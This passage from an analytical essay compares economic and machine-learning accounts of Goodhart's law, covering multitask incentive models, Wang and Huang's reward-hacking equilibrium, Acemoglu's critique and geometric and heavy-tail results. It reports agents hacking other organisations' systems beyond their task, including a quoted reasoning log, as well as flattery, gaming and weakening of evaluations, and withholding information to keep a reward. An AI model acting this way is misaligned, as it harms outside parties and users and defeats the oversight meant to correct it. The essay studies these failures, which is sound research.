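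They consider two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything the reward leaves out, which is hard without a list of those things. The other is to update the reward regularly to cover whatever the person currently cares about most. In the example, the designer would reward revenue and engagement while these are scarce, and switch to diversity and well-being once those fall behind. Small steps of this kind always help if the robot sacrifices neglected qualities only to raise rewarded ones. Without that assumption, the safest choice is to turn the robot off at once. Updating also requires the designer to know the state of all four qualities, including the community's well-being, which was missing from the reward because it is hard to measure.

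### Wang and Huang's equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the strongest claim for the multitask model. They argue that reward hacking is a structural result of optimising any agent against a limited evaluation, whatever training method its developers use. They start from five axioms, which they hope no alignment researcher would deny:

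1. The quality of an answer has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. When an agent has several tools, some pairs of them add dimensions of their own, such as whether it passes the right output from one tool to the next.

The main result also assumes, beyond this list, that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. For qualities that the evaluation covers, the agent's weight is a mixture of the evaluator's weight and the weight the developers (the "principal" in economic terms) actually place on that quality. For the others, only the developers' weight counts, and it counts for less. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. At λ = 0.5, the evaluation and the agent's absorbed sense of what its developers want matter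 equally.

From this, Wang and Huang derive that the agent never puts more effort into unevaluated qualities than the developers would like. It usually puts in less, so the developers get a worse result than the same effort could have produced. Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has 10 units of effort, and the evaluation covers one quality with the correct weight.

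| λ | Effort on the evaluated quality | Effort on the other | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

Some loss is inevitable in this model, but it may be too small to notice. How much it matters depends on λ, which Wang and Huang propose to estimate by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

They also propose a "distortion index", the agent's weight on a quality divided by the developers' weight. They say engineers can calculate it before releasing a system by examining how the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, responds to each quality. According to their corollary, an evaluated quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. The example contradicts this when the evaluator's weight is 0.9 instead of 1 and λ is 0.5. The evaluated quality then has an index of 0.95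 but gets 7.8 units of effort instead of the ideal 5, because the other quality has an index of 0.5 and effort depends on how the two indices compare. The index is also the same for every unevaluated quality, so engineers cannot use it to tell which omission matters most.

The second proposition concerns an agent's tools. If half of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 33 dimensions of quality and one with 100 tools has at least 2,575. A team that can run three checks per tool covers about 90 per cent of the dimensions for the first agent and 12 per cent for the second. The argument is sound given the axioms, and people who have tested complicated software will find it plausible.

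Wang and Huang's model does not support their further inference that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls. If the evaluation covers three of 10 equally important qualities, and λ is 0.5 as before, the loss is 5.7 per cent. With three of 100 it is 1.3 per cent, and with three of 1,000 it is about 0.15 per cent. An agent that faces almost no evaluation acts almost entirely on what it has absorbed of the developers' wishes, like the worker on a flat wage. Real systems may well behave worse as their tools multiply, but probably because they have absorbed less of those wishes than the model assumes.

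Wang and Huang also give a weak answer to the objection that a single overall score can cover every dimension at once. They reply that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so hides nearly everything. But the developers' own objective in the model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score that matched it would leave nothing to exploit. Such a score is difficult to produce, and counting how many numbers an evaluation outputs does not measure that difficulty.

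Wang and Huang end the paper with two conjectures, which they label as unproven. They assume that an agent's work becomes harder to evaluate as the agent becomes more capable, and that the agent can also deliberately make it harder to evaluate. The first conjecture is that an agent below some level of capability puts all its resources into the work itself (the Goodhart regime), while an agent above that level puts some into weakening the evaluation (the Campbell regime). Their partial argument is that additional work brings smaller and smaller gains, so at some point weakening the evaluation brings more. They have not shown in general that this switch happens only once. The second conjecture is that there is a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves its developers worse off.

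### Effort, cost and participation

In Wang and Huang's title, "equilibrium" means only the agent's best response to a given evaluation. The developers in their model choose nothing, whereas the employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model chooses the pay, knowing how the worker will respond.

Effort is the easiest concept to translate into machine learning, and Wang and Huang treat it as computation. A coding agent with a limited number of steps can spend them on passing tests or on writing readable code, much as the worker splits 10 hours. But some reward hacking uses no scarce resource. A flattering answer takes no more computation than a frank one, so a chatbot that flatters its users has not necessarily saved effort by doing so. Holmström and Milgrom's footnote on inflating the measure comes closer to this case, although the manipulation it describes still wastes something.

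The agent's cost is harder to identify in a language model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which applies Holmström's work on teams to language models, defines moral hazard as the incentive problem that arises when an action is costly to the agent and others cannot fully observe it. A model does not get tired, and the developer pays for the electricity, so computation is costly to the model only in the sense that training can penalise long answers.

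The central advice to pay weakly for what one can measure applies differently to a trained model. Pay influences a worker because the worker weighs it against a reluctance to do more. The boat in the lagoon has no such reluctance, so smaller scores alone would not change its best behaviour. A weak incentive therefore has to mean a small weight relative to something else, such as another reward or a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. Stopping training early may have a similar effect.

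A flat wage has no equivalent for the boat, because a constant reward would teach it nothing. The closest parallel to a worker on a flat wage is a language model that has learned from human writing and can answer questions passably before anyone rewards it. That ability is a little like the 10 hours the worker willingly works, and heavy training on a narrow reward could damage it.

Developers also differ from employers in what they can observe. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites the economists Laffont and Martimort, who showed that conflicting goals create a principal-agent problem only if the agent has private information. Otherwise, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly. Developers can record every word a model produces and rerun the model as often as they like, which no employer can do with a worker, but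 they may still be unable to judge whether a long program is correct. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also points out that nobody can be sure what today's AI agents are optimising. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) recommends frequent audits, another idea familiar from economics, but an audit helps only if the auditor can recognise bad work.

Participation means that the agent must prefer the job to walking away. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the fixed part of the wage ensures this, partly by compensating the worker for the risk of noisy pay. A machine learning model cannot decline to be trained and needs no compensation, so the older, risk-based explanation of weak incentives does not apply to it. The result about essential but unmeasured work still applies, because it holds even for a worker who does not mind risk.

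Although a model cannot quit, its task can end, which weakens penalties. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to leave. Nothing more happens to the assistant after the user leaves, but a disruptive answer could keep harming the user. The assistant may therefore gamble on such an answer to keep the user, just as a company's owners may gamble when creditors will bear most of the losses. A larger penalty for the bad outcome does not solve this if it would apply after the assistant's process has ended.

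Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted a more basic difference. Human agents have their own desires, which pay has to compete with, while the designer sets an AI system's goal. They answered that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. That is true, but rewards also work differently in the two cases. A bonus for test scores changes what a teacher does this year, and if the school withdraws it, the teacher may go back to teaching pupils to reason. Training changes the model itself, so the rewarded behavior will continue after the rewards stop. Economists can usually take an agent's preferences as given when they choose the pay, but in training the reward helps to produce the preferences.

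### Acemoglu on distorted intelligence

*Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, which newspapers printed in September and October 2026, centres on the permanence of training. Its author, Daron Acemoglu (2026), is an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. He discusses that year's security breaches, in which agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems. He blames reinforcement learning that relentlessly optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, which he thinks produces cheating, flattery and overconfidence. He does not think the breaches show that AI is becoming too advanced to control. His argument is close to Goodhart's law and the multitask model, although he names neither.

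His evidence about the breaches consists of two statements. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they acknowledged in their reasoning log that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic attributed its own breaches to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both statements are consistent with training that rewarded finishing the task and gave too little weight to everything else. Neither shows which reward was responsible, and the log also shows that the agents could recognise the limit they were breaking.

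Acemoglu suspects that this happens because companies take one large model and train it in turn for coding, legal work, advanced mathematics and so on, adjusting the whole model each time. Each round might add a skill through "a type of 'overfitting'" that distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can know for sure because the models are so complex and opaque. By overfitting he means damage to behaviour outside the task, which is not the word's usual sense. Researchers could look for such damage by testing a model on unrelated work before and after each round of training, but the article reports no such test.

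He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine and faulty steering and brakes. He recommends simpler metrics, which he thinks would be harder to game. He also recommends that companies use models only for narrow purposes, each with carefully calibrated measures.

The multitask model gives little support to the call for simpler metrics, because the employer who paid per item already had the simplest metric available and it did not protect quality. The model suggests paying less for the count or finding a way to measure quality as well, and firms that use several metrics follow the same reasoning. Simplicity can still help, since a complicated score may contain more errors for a system to exploit. A simple metric is therefore safer when it covers everything that matters, as the correctness of an answer to a mathematics problem may do.

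Acemoglu's proposal for narrow domains has better support. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer who can group tasks freely should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another. The employer can then tie the first worker's pay closely to results without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. But Holmström and Milgrom warn that quality and output often belong to the same task and cannot be separated. Acemoglu's example of a model used only for legal work has the same problem, because a single profession includes work that is easy to measure and work that is not. It is easy to check whether a cited case exists but hard to check whether the advice is wise, and a legal model trained on clients' approval could learn to flatter them.

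Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of outside activities is more relevant to the breaches. They find that the harder performance is to measure, the more an employer should restrict what else the worker may do on the job, and they suggest this is one reason bureaucracies have rigid rules. OpenAI's agents caused the harm by leaving their assigned task, so limiting the systems they could reach would address it more directly than a narrower subject or a better score.

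Acemoglu also asks whose objectives a model should serve, given that the interests of AI companies' leaders differ from those of workers and people in poorer countries. The basic multitask model has a single employer whose wishes define good work, so a company that wants engagement and gets it from its AI model has no incentive problem, whatever happens to the users. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws a similar parallel with corporate law, where investors cannot write rules for every situation their managers will face, but it too concerns agents who fail the people they work for.

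### Those who see a wider risk

Acemoglu was responding to people whose fears about AI go beyond bad metrics. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) reports an earlier version of his argument, posted on X, alongside theirs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at about 10 per cent, a personal judgment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the concern but said that competition prevents the company from slowing down alone.

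Their argument can hold even if Acemoglu is right about metrics. *Governing AI Agents* cites a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more fully, scoring higher on the measure while doing worse on the real goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly showed that a fixed reward that omits part of the real goal does more harm the further a system can optimize it. If Wang and Huang's first conjecture is right, a capable enough system would also interfere with its evaluation, so developers' usual remedy, improving the metric, might stop working. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered a similar possibility in 2018, that a system might withhold information to keep its current reward if it predicts a change.

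Acemoglu later restated his position in posts that Gans (2026) collected with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu argues that people confuse intelligence with goal-driven, autonomous behaviour, which plants and insects also have. The definition of intelligence matters less for safety than he suggests, because a system that persistently pursues the wrong goal can do damage whether or not it counts as intelligent.

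He and his opponents disagree more substantively about how far skills spread. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a system trained to excel at a few things, such as mathematics and coding, will easily learn the rest. Hanson lists "Goodhearting of metrics" among the possible reasons for recent rapid gains. If Hanson is right, narrow training produces mostly narrow systems, and a sudden leap to general superintelligence is less likely. If skills spread widely, a legal or coding model could acquire abilities that nobody trained it for, and keeping it to one domain would offer less protection.

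Better metrics would also not solve the problem that Hubinger and colleagues called inner alignment. During training, a model with a goal of its own could score well on an accurate metric because scoring well serves that goal. The multitask model doesn't cover this case, because its worker gains nothing by seeming to care about the employer's aims. Acemoglu says he sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control. His opponents doubt that developers know how to train and monitor them that well.

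## What each field took from the other

### What counts as borrowing

Economists and machine learning researchers often cite each other's work on Goodhart's law, but a citation in an introduction may have no effect on the rest of the paper. A field has changed a concept when the borrowed work gives the concept a new definition, result or practice. One way to check is to ask whether the paper's argument would still hold without the borrowed work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues remarked in 2016 that economists know their problem as Goodhart's law, but their argument doesn't depend on the remark. Wang and Huang's main proposition, however, follows from the multitask model they borrowed. To define strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues needed the economists' idea of a game in which one side moves first.

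This test misses the influence of a shared name, which can lead people to compare cases they would otherwise have treated as unrelated bugs, such as a boat that circles in a lagoon and a pneumonia detector that recognises hospitals. That may have been the law's main benefit to machine learning, but it is hard to measure.

### Who uses Hennessy and Goodhart's paper

Goodhart himself wrote about machine learning in a 2023 paper with Hennessy, which makes it the obvious place to look for an exchange between the fields. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists no citations for the journal article or for the copy held by the London School of Economics. The index is incomplete, because at least four works cite the paper.

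Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) discuss Hennessy and Goodhart's work in one sentence of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, noting that Hennessy and Goodhart study a model that evaluates people's actions, whereas their own paper studies reinforcement learning. Their results do not use Hennessy and Goodhart's ideas of Goodhart bias, manipulation costs or corrected coefficients.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a 2020 version of Hennessy and Goodhart's paper as an attempt to protect machine learning models against the Lucas critique. They return to it under future work, because their theory includes no adversaries, which real systems will face. They classify the paper's problem as an "evasion attack", a computer security term for changing an input to fool a model that is already trained. The term fits a firm that borrows cash over the new year. But Hennessy and Goodhart's social planner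 counts the attackers' expenses as a loss, which people defending a system do not usually do.

Björkegren and colleagues, the economists who ran the experiment in Kenya, had already released their own estimator in April 2020, so they probably did not need the paper to develop it.

The fourth work does build on Hennessy and Goodhart's 2023 paper, but Hennessy is one of its two authors. Gamba and Hennessy say they drew much of their inspiration from Frankel and Kartik and, "to a lesser extent", from Hennessy and Goodhart. They keep the basic story of a lender who publishes a model and then faces borrowers who respond to it, but not the Ridge and Lasso penalties. Their main models are logit and probit, standard ways to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which statisticians used long before the current wave of machine learning. So the link between Goodhart bias and Ridge or Lasso,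 the part of the 2023 paper that most justified "machine learning" in its title, has had little use even in its closest successor.

### A geometric account of the law

Karwowski and colleagues drew more on the law's name than on Goodhart's later work. They quote his 1975 sentence and give Strathern's wording as a simpler version, without citing her. They then define "Goodharting" as something neither sentence describes, in which training on a proxy first improves performance on the true objective and then, beyond a critical point, makes it worse. Under this definition, the boat race counts as Goodharting only if the agent got better at racing before it found the lagoon.

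They describe an agent's behaviour as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each possible behaviour is then a point in space, and together the points fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, the one in which total reward rises fastest. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two differ.

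Suppose an automated website has 6 hours of computing time a day. A long article takes 2 hours and a gossip item takes 1, and each brings one click. Readers gain 3 units of value from each article and lose 1 from each gossip item. Because training rewards only clicks, it at first increases both at the same rate.

| Stage of training | Articles | Gossip items | Clicks | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
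| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing time runs out | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

Clicks and value rise together until the time runs out. After that, the only way to get more clicks is to replace an article with two gossip items, which adds one click and lowers the value to readers by 5. Geometrically, the point has reached a side of the shape and has to move along it, away from what readers want. If a gossip item were worth 2 to readers, two of them would be worth more than the article they replaced, and further training would do no harm.

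The website example resembles Holmström and Milgrom's worker who earns a bonus for each item, but Karwowski and colleagues do not cite that work. They do cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model also relies on limited resources.

Researchers tested how often training an agent on a proxy reward ends up lowering the true reward. They generated thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They then trained agents on each proxy with increasing intensity. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 experiments.

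Karwowski and colleagues call Goodharting "pervasive" in a heading and "common (albeit not universal)" in the text beneath it. The second description better fits the rate they report. They counted any fall in the true reward, however small, and the rate depends on how different they made the proxies. Developers cannot use it to estimate how likely the problem is for a language model trained on people's ratings.

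The geometry also suggests when to stop training. If a developer knows that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most some angle θ, they can stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. Training further would reduce at least one of the rewards that could still be the true one. On the website, the angle is about 63 degrees, so the rule requires clicks to rise at 89 per cent of the original rate or more. Sliding along the limit raises them at only about 32 per cent, so training stops at two articles and two gossip items. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 18 degrees would require only 31 per cent and would continue to six gossip items.

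In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward when the developer had the correct angle. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it guards against a worst case that is usually not the real one. Similarly, Hennessy and Goodhart's correction works only if the lender knows the cost of cheating. Both methods require someone to measure first how far the proxy can go wrong.

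### Why the size of rare errors matters

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang leave out training and study what happens when someone keeps only the highest-scoring options. As in Majka and El-Mhamdi's later paper, the score M is the goal G plus an error ξ.

An option can reach the top of a list because it is excellent, because its error is large, or both. If errors follow a bell curve, huge errors almost never happen, so the top options are usually good as well as lucky. Some errors have heavy tails, so extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, most videos' view counts might be off by a few per cent, while a handful include a million fake views. The videos at the top of that list will mostly be the ones with fake views.

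If a score and a goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all options and the errors follow a bell curve, the score stays informative until someone selects roughly the best one in 50 billion. If the errors are heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. With the same heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

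Those limits come from a rule of thumb, and they vary with the goal as well as the error. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, both have heavy tails, but the error's are heavier. The rule sets the limit at selecting one in 256, but the harm begins only at about one in 4 million. If the goal has the heavier tail, stricter selection keeps improving the results, because the most extreme scores then mostly reflect real quality.

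Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the shape of the errors' distribution is not enough to predict the outcome either. In their example of the strong form, where the largest errors go with the lowest values of the goal, errors with lighter tails, meaning that extreme errors are rarer, do more damage. Doubling the threshold for the measure M cuts the average goal to a quarter in one setting of their model, and to a sixteenth in another with lighter tails. A developer would therefore need to know how the errors are related to the goal, but in practice developers observe neither. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying the tails of the proxies used in real applications, since developers can observe those.

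El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails appear when an algorithm changes the people it serves. They simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The designers know the user's original taste but underestimate this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on that measure produced a real satisfaction of only 986, compared with about 56,500 for the best version.

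Part of this gap comes from the formula for satisfaction. In a single round, it gives 100,000 points for a perfect match and only about 100 for a recommendation that misses by 0.1, so a small misjudgement of the drift greatly reduces satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence that the law applies in practice.

The user's drifting taste is a case of the Lucas critique, since it changes in response to the algorithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite Lucas and mention research in finance on how trades move the market they take place in. But their theorems use neither, and their simulation does not explain why the user's taste drifts, which an economist would try to do in a model.

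### A question both fields were asking

No economist seems to have used the geometric account or the results on tails. This is partly a matter of timing, because Gamba and Hennessy's conference draft dates from February 2024, eight months before El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper. Economists and machine learning researchers also publish in different places and rarely use the same terms.

Frankel and Kartik's "muddled" information and Majka and El-Mhamdi's dependent errors both concern whether the people with the largest distortions are the good cases or the bad ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not cite Frankel and Kartik, and an economist might have questioned one of their conclusions.

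For normally distributed errors, they find that the average goal among candidates who score above a given threshold is higher when error and goal are negatively related, meaning that weaker candidates exaggerate more. Gamba and Hennessy's weaker borrowers do exaggerate more. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 2, exaggeration has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.5. Borrowers who pass a very high cut-off are then, on average, about an eighth better than they would be if quality and exaggeration were unrelated, which seems to benefit the lender.

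But when weaker borrowers exaggerate more, scores also bunch together, and fewer people pass the same cut-off. A lender with money for 100 loans would have to lower the cut-off to make them all, and its borrowers would be about 8 per cent worse than if exaggeration and quality were unrelated. So whether the relationship helps depends on whether the lender fixes the cut-off or the number of loans, a detail that economists who study lending have to specify.

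### What economists took from machine learning

Economists have borrowed methods from machine learning more readily than its versions of Goodhart's law. Gamba and Hennessy describe a 2019 paper by the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, who studied people whose own reports help to train a model. People may gain by misreporting, even though the model tries to predict what each of them would like best. The model uses Lasso, which drops covariates that look weak, so a person's report of a covariate affects the prediction only if Lasso keeps that covariate. The person should therefore ask what is probably true in the cases where the report matters, much as a juror might reason that a vote counts only when the others are evenly split. For instance, if Lasso is more likely to keep a covariate when chance has exaggerated its effect, the person may do better to understate its value.

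This result passes the test because it depends on a feature of Lasso. It also concerns people who respond to a model, an old subject in economics, and it does not rely on machine learning's account of Goodhart's law.

Björkegren and colleagues combined the fields more closely, seeking a replacement for standard machine learning models that would keep working when everyone can see the rule. To explain what was new, they contrasted manipulation with "covariate shift", a machine learning term for a model that meets a different mix of cases after training. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who make frequent phone calls have high incomes. If a lender expands into a region with fewer frequent callers, the mix of cases changes, but a frequent caller may still have a 60 per cent chance of a high income. If 50 people with low incomes start making more calls to impress the lender, only 60 of 150 frequent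 callers have high incomes, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. The model causes this second change because people react to its rule.

That distinction puts Goodhart's 1975 point in terms that a machine learning researcher can use. The estimator needs economics to predict the response, and penalised regression to make it practical to choose a few measures from more than a thousand. Autor and colleagues also depend on both fields, since their definitions of external and internal alignment apply to a model that learns by minimising a loss.

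Economists have made less use of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect. RePEc lists six works that cite their paper, including one by Manheim. The closest to Goodhart's own subject is a 2019 report on complexity in financial regulation, by Prasanna Gai and colleagues for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. An idea that began at a central bank thus returned to financial regulators through a paper partly about AI. Another is a 2025 working paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner on economic growth and existential risk from AI. These citations show that some economists know the classification, but not that they use it to sort their own cases. The economists' models of manipulated scores do not seem to use it. They divide cases by who faces which costs, which is more useful to a lender because it determines how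 to change the score.

Some vocabulary has also moved between the fields. Writers on AI turned Goodhart's name into a verb, and the economist Robin Hanson uses it that way in his phrase "Goodhearting of metrics". His usage is weak evidence that economists in general have adopted the verb, because he once shared a blog with the founder of LessWrong. "Reward hacking" is still used mostly in writing on AI. Economists already had "gaming", "manipulation" and "moral hazard" for the behaviour of people, and had little need for another term until they began to write about trained models.

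### Proxy failure

*Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (2023), by Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza, was an ambitious attempt from outside both fields to join them. Writing in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the four argue that economics, education, machine learning and ecology had each found and named the same problem, and they propose a common term, "proxy failure". In their account, when a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They add that the failure is often only partial.

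The regulator in the article can be an animal as well as a person or an office. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail favours males that put more into their tails, even if they are no healthier than others. The article develops the idea for neuroscience, economics and ecology, and mentions machine learning as another field with the same problem.

The phrase "rewards or selects" lets the definition of proxy failure cover both the bank's loan applicants and the boat in its lagoon. Applicants respond to a reward, while training selects whatever behaviour scores well, somewhat as evolution does. Neither the boat nor the peacock has to understand the measure, so proxy failure fits the boat more easily than Goodhart's 1975 sentence does.

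Some of this may have come from research on AI. Manheim and Garrabrant had also described a regulator, a goal and a proxy, and RePEc lists a 2019 paper by Braganza, on how scientists choose sample sizes, as citing them. But the article also draws on older work in several fields, and a definition this general could have come from biology or economics.

The journal publishes such articles with commentaries by other researchers. In one commentary, the philosopher Heather Browning applied the idea to animal welfare science, where people have to judge how an animal feels from things they can measure.

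The definition of "proxy failure" is so broad that it leaves out what a person needs to know to fix a particular case. A lender can ask what it would cost an applicant to open another account, and a developer can change the boat's reward, but no one can do either for the peahen. Calling a new problem "proxy failure" does not show which of these cases it resembles.
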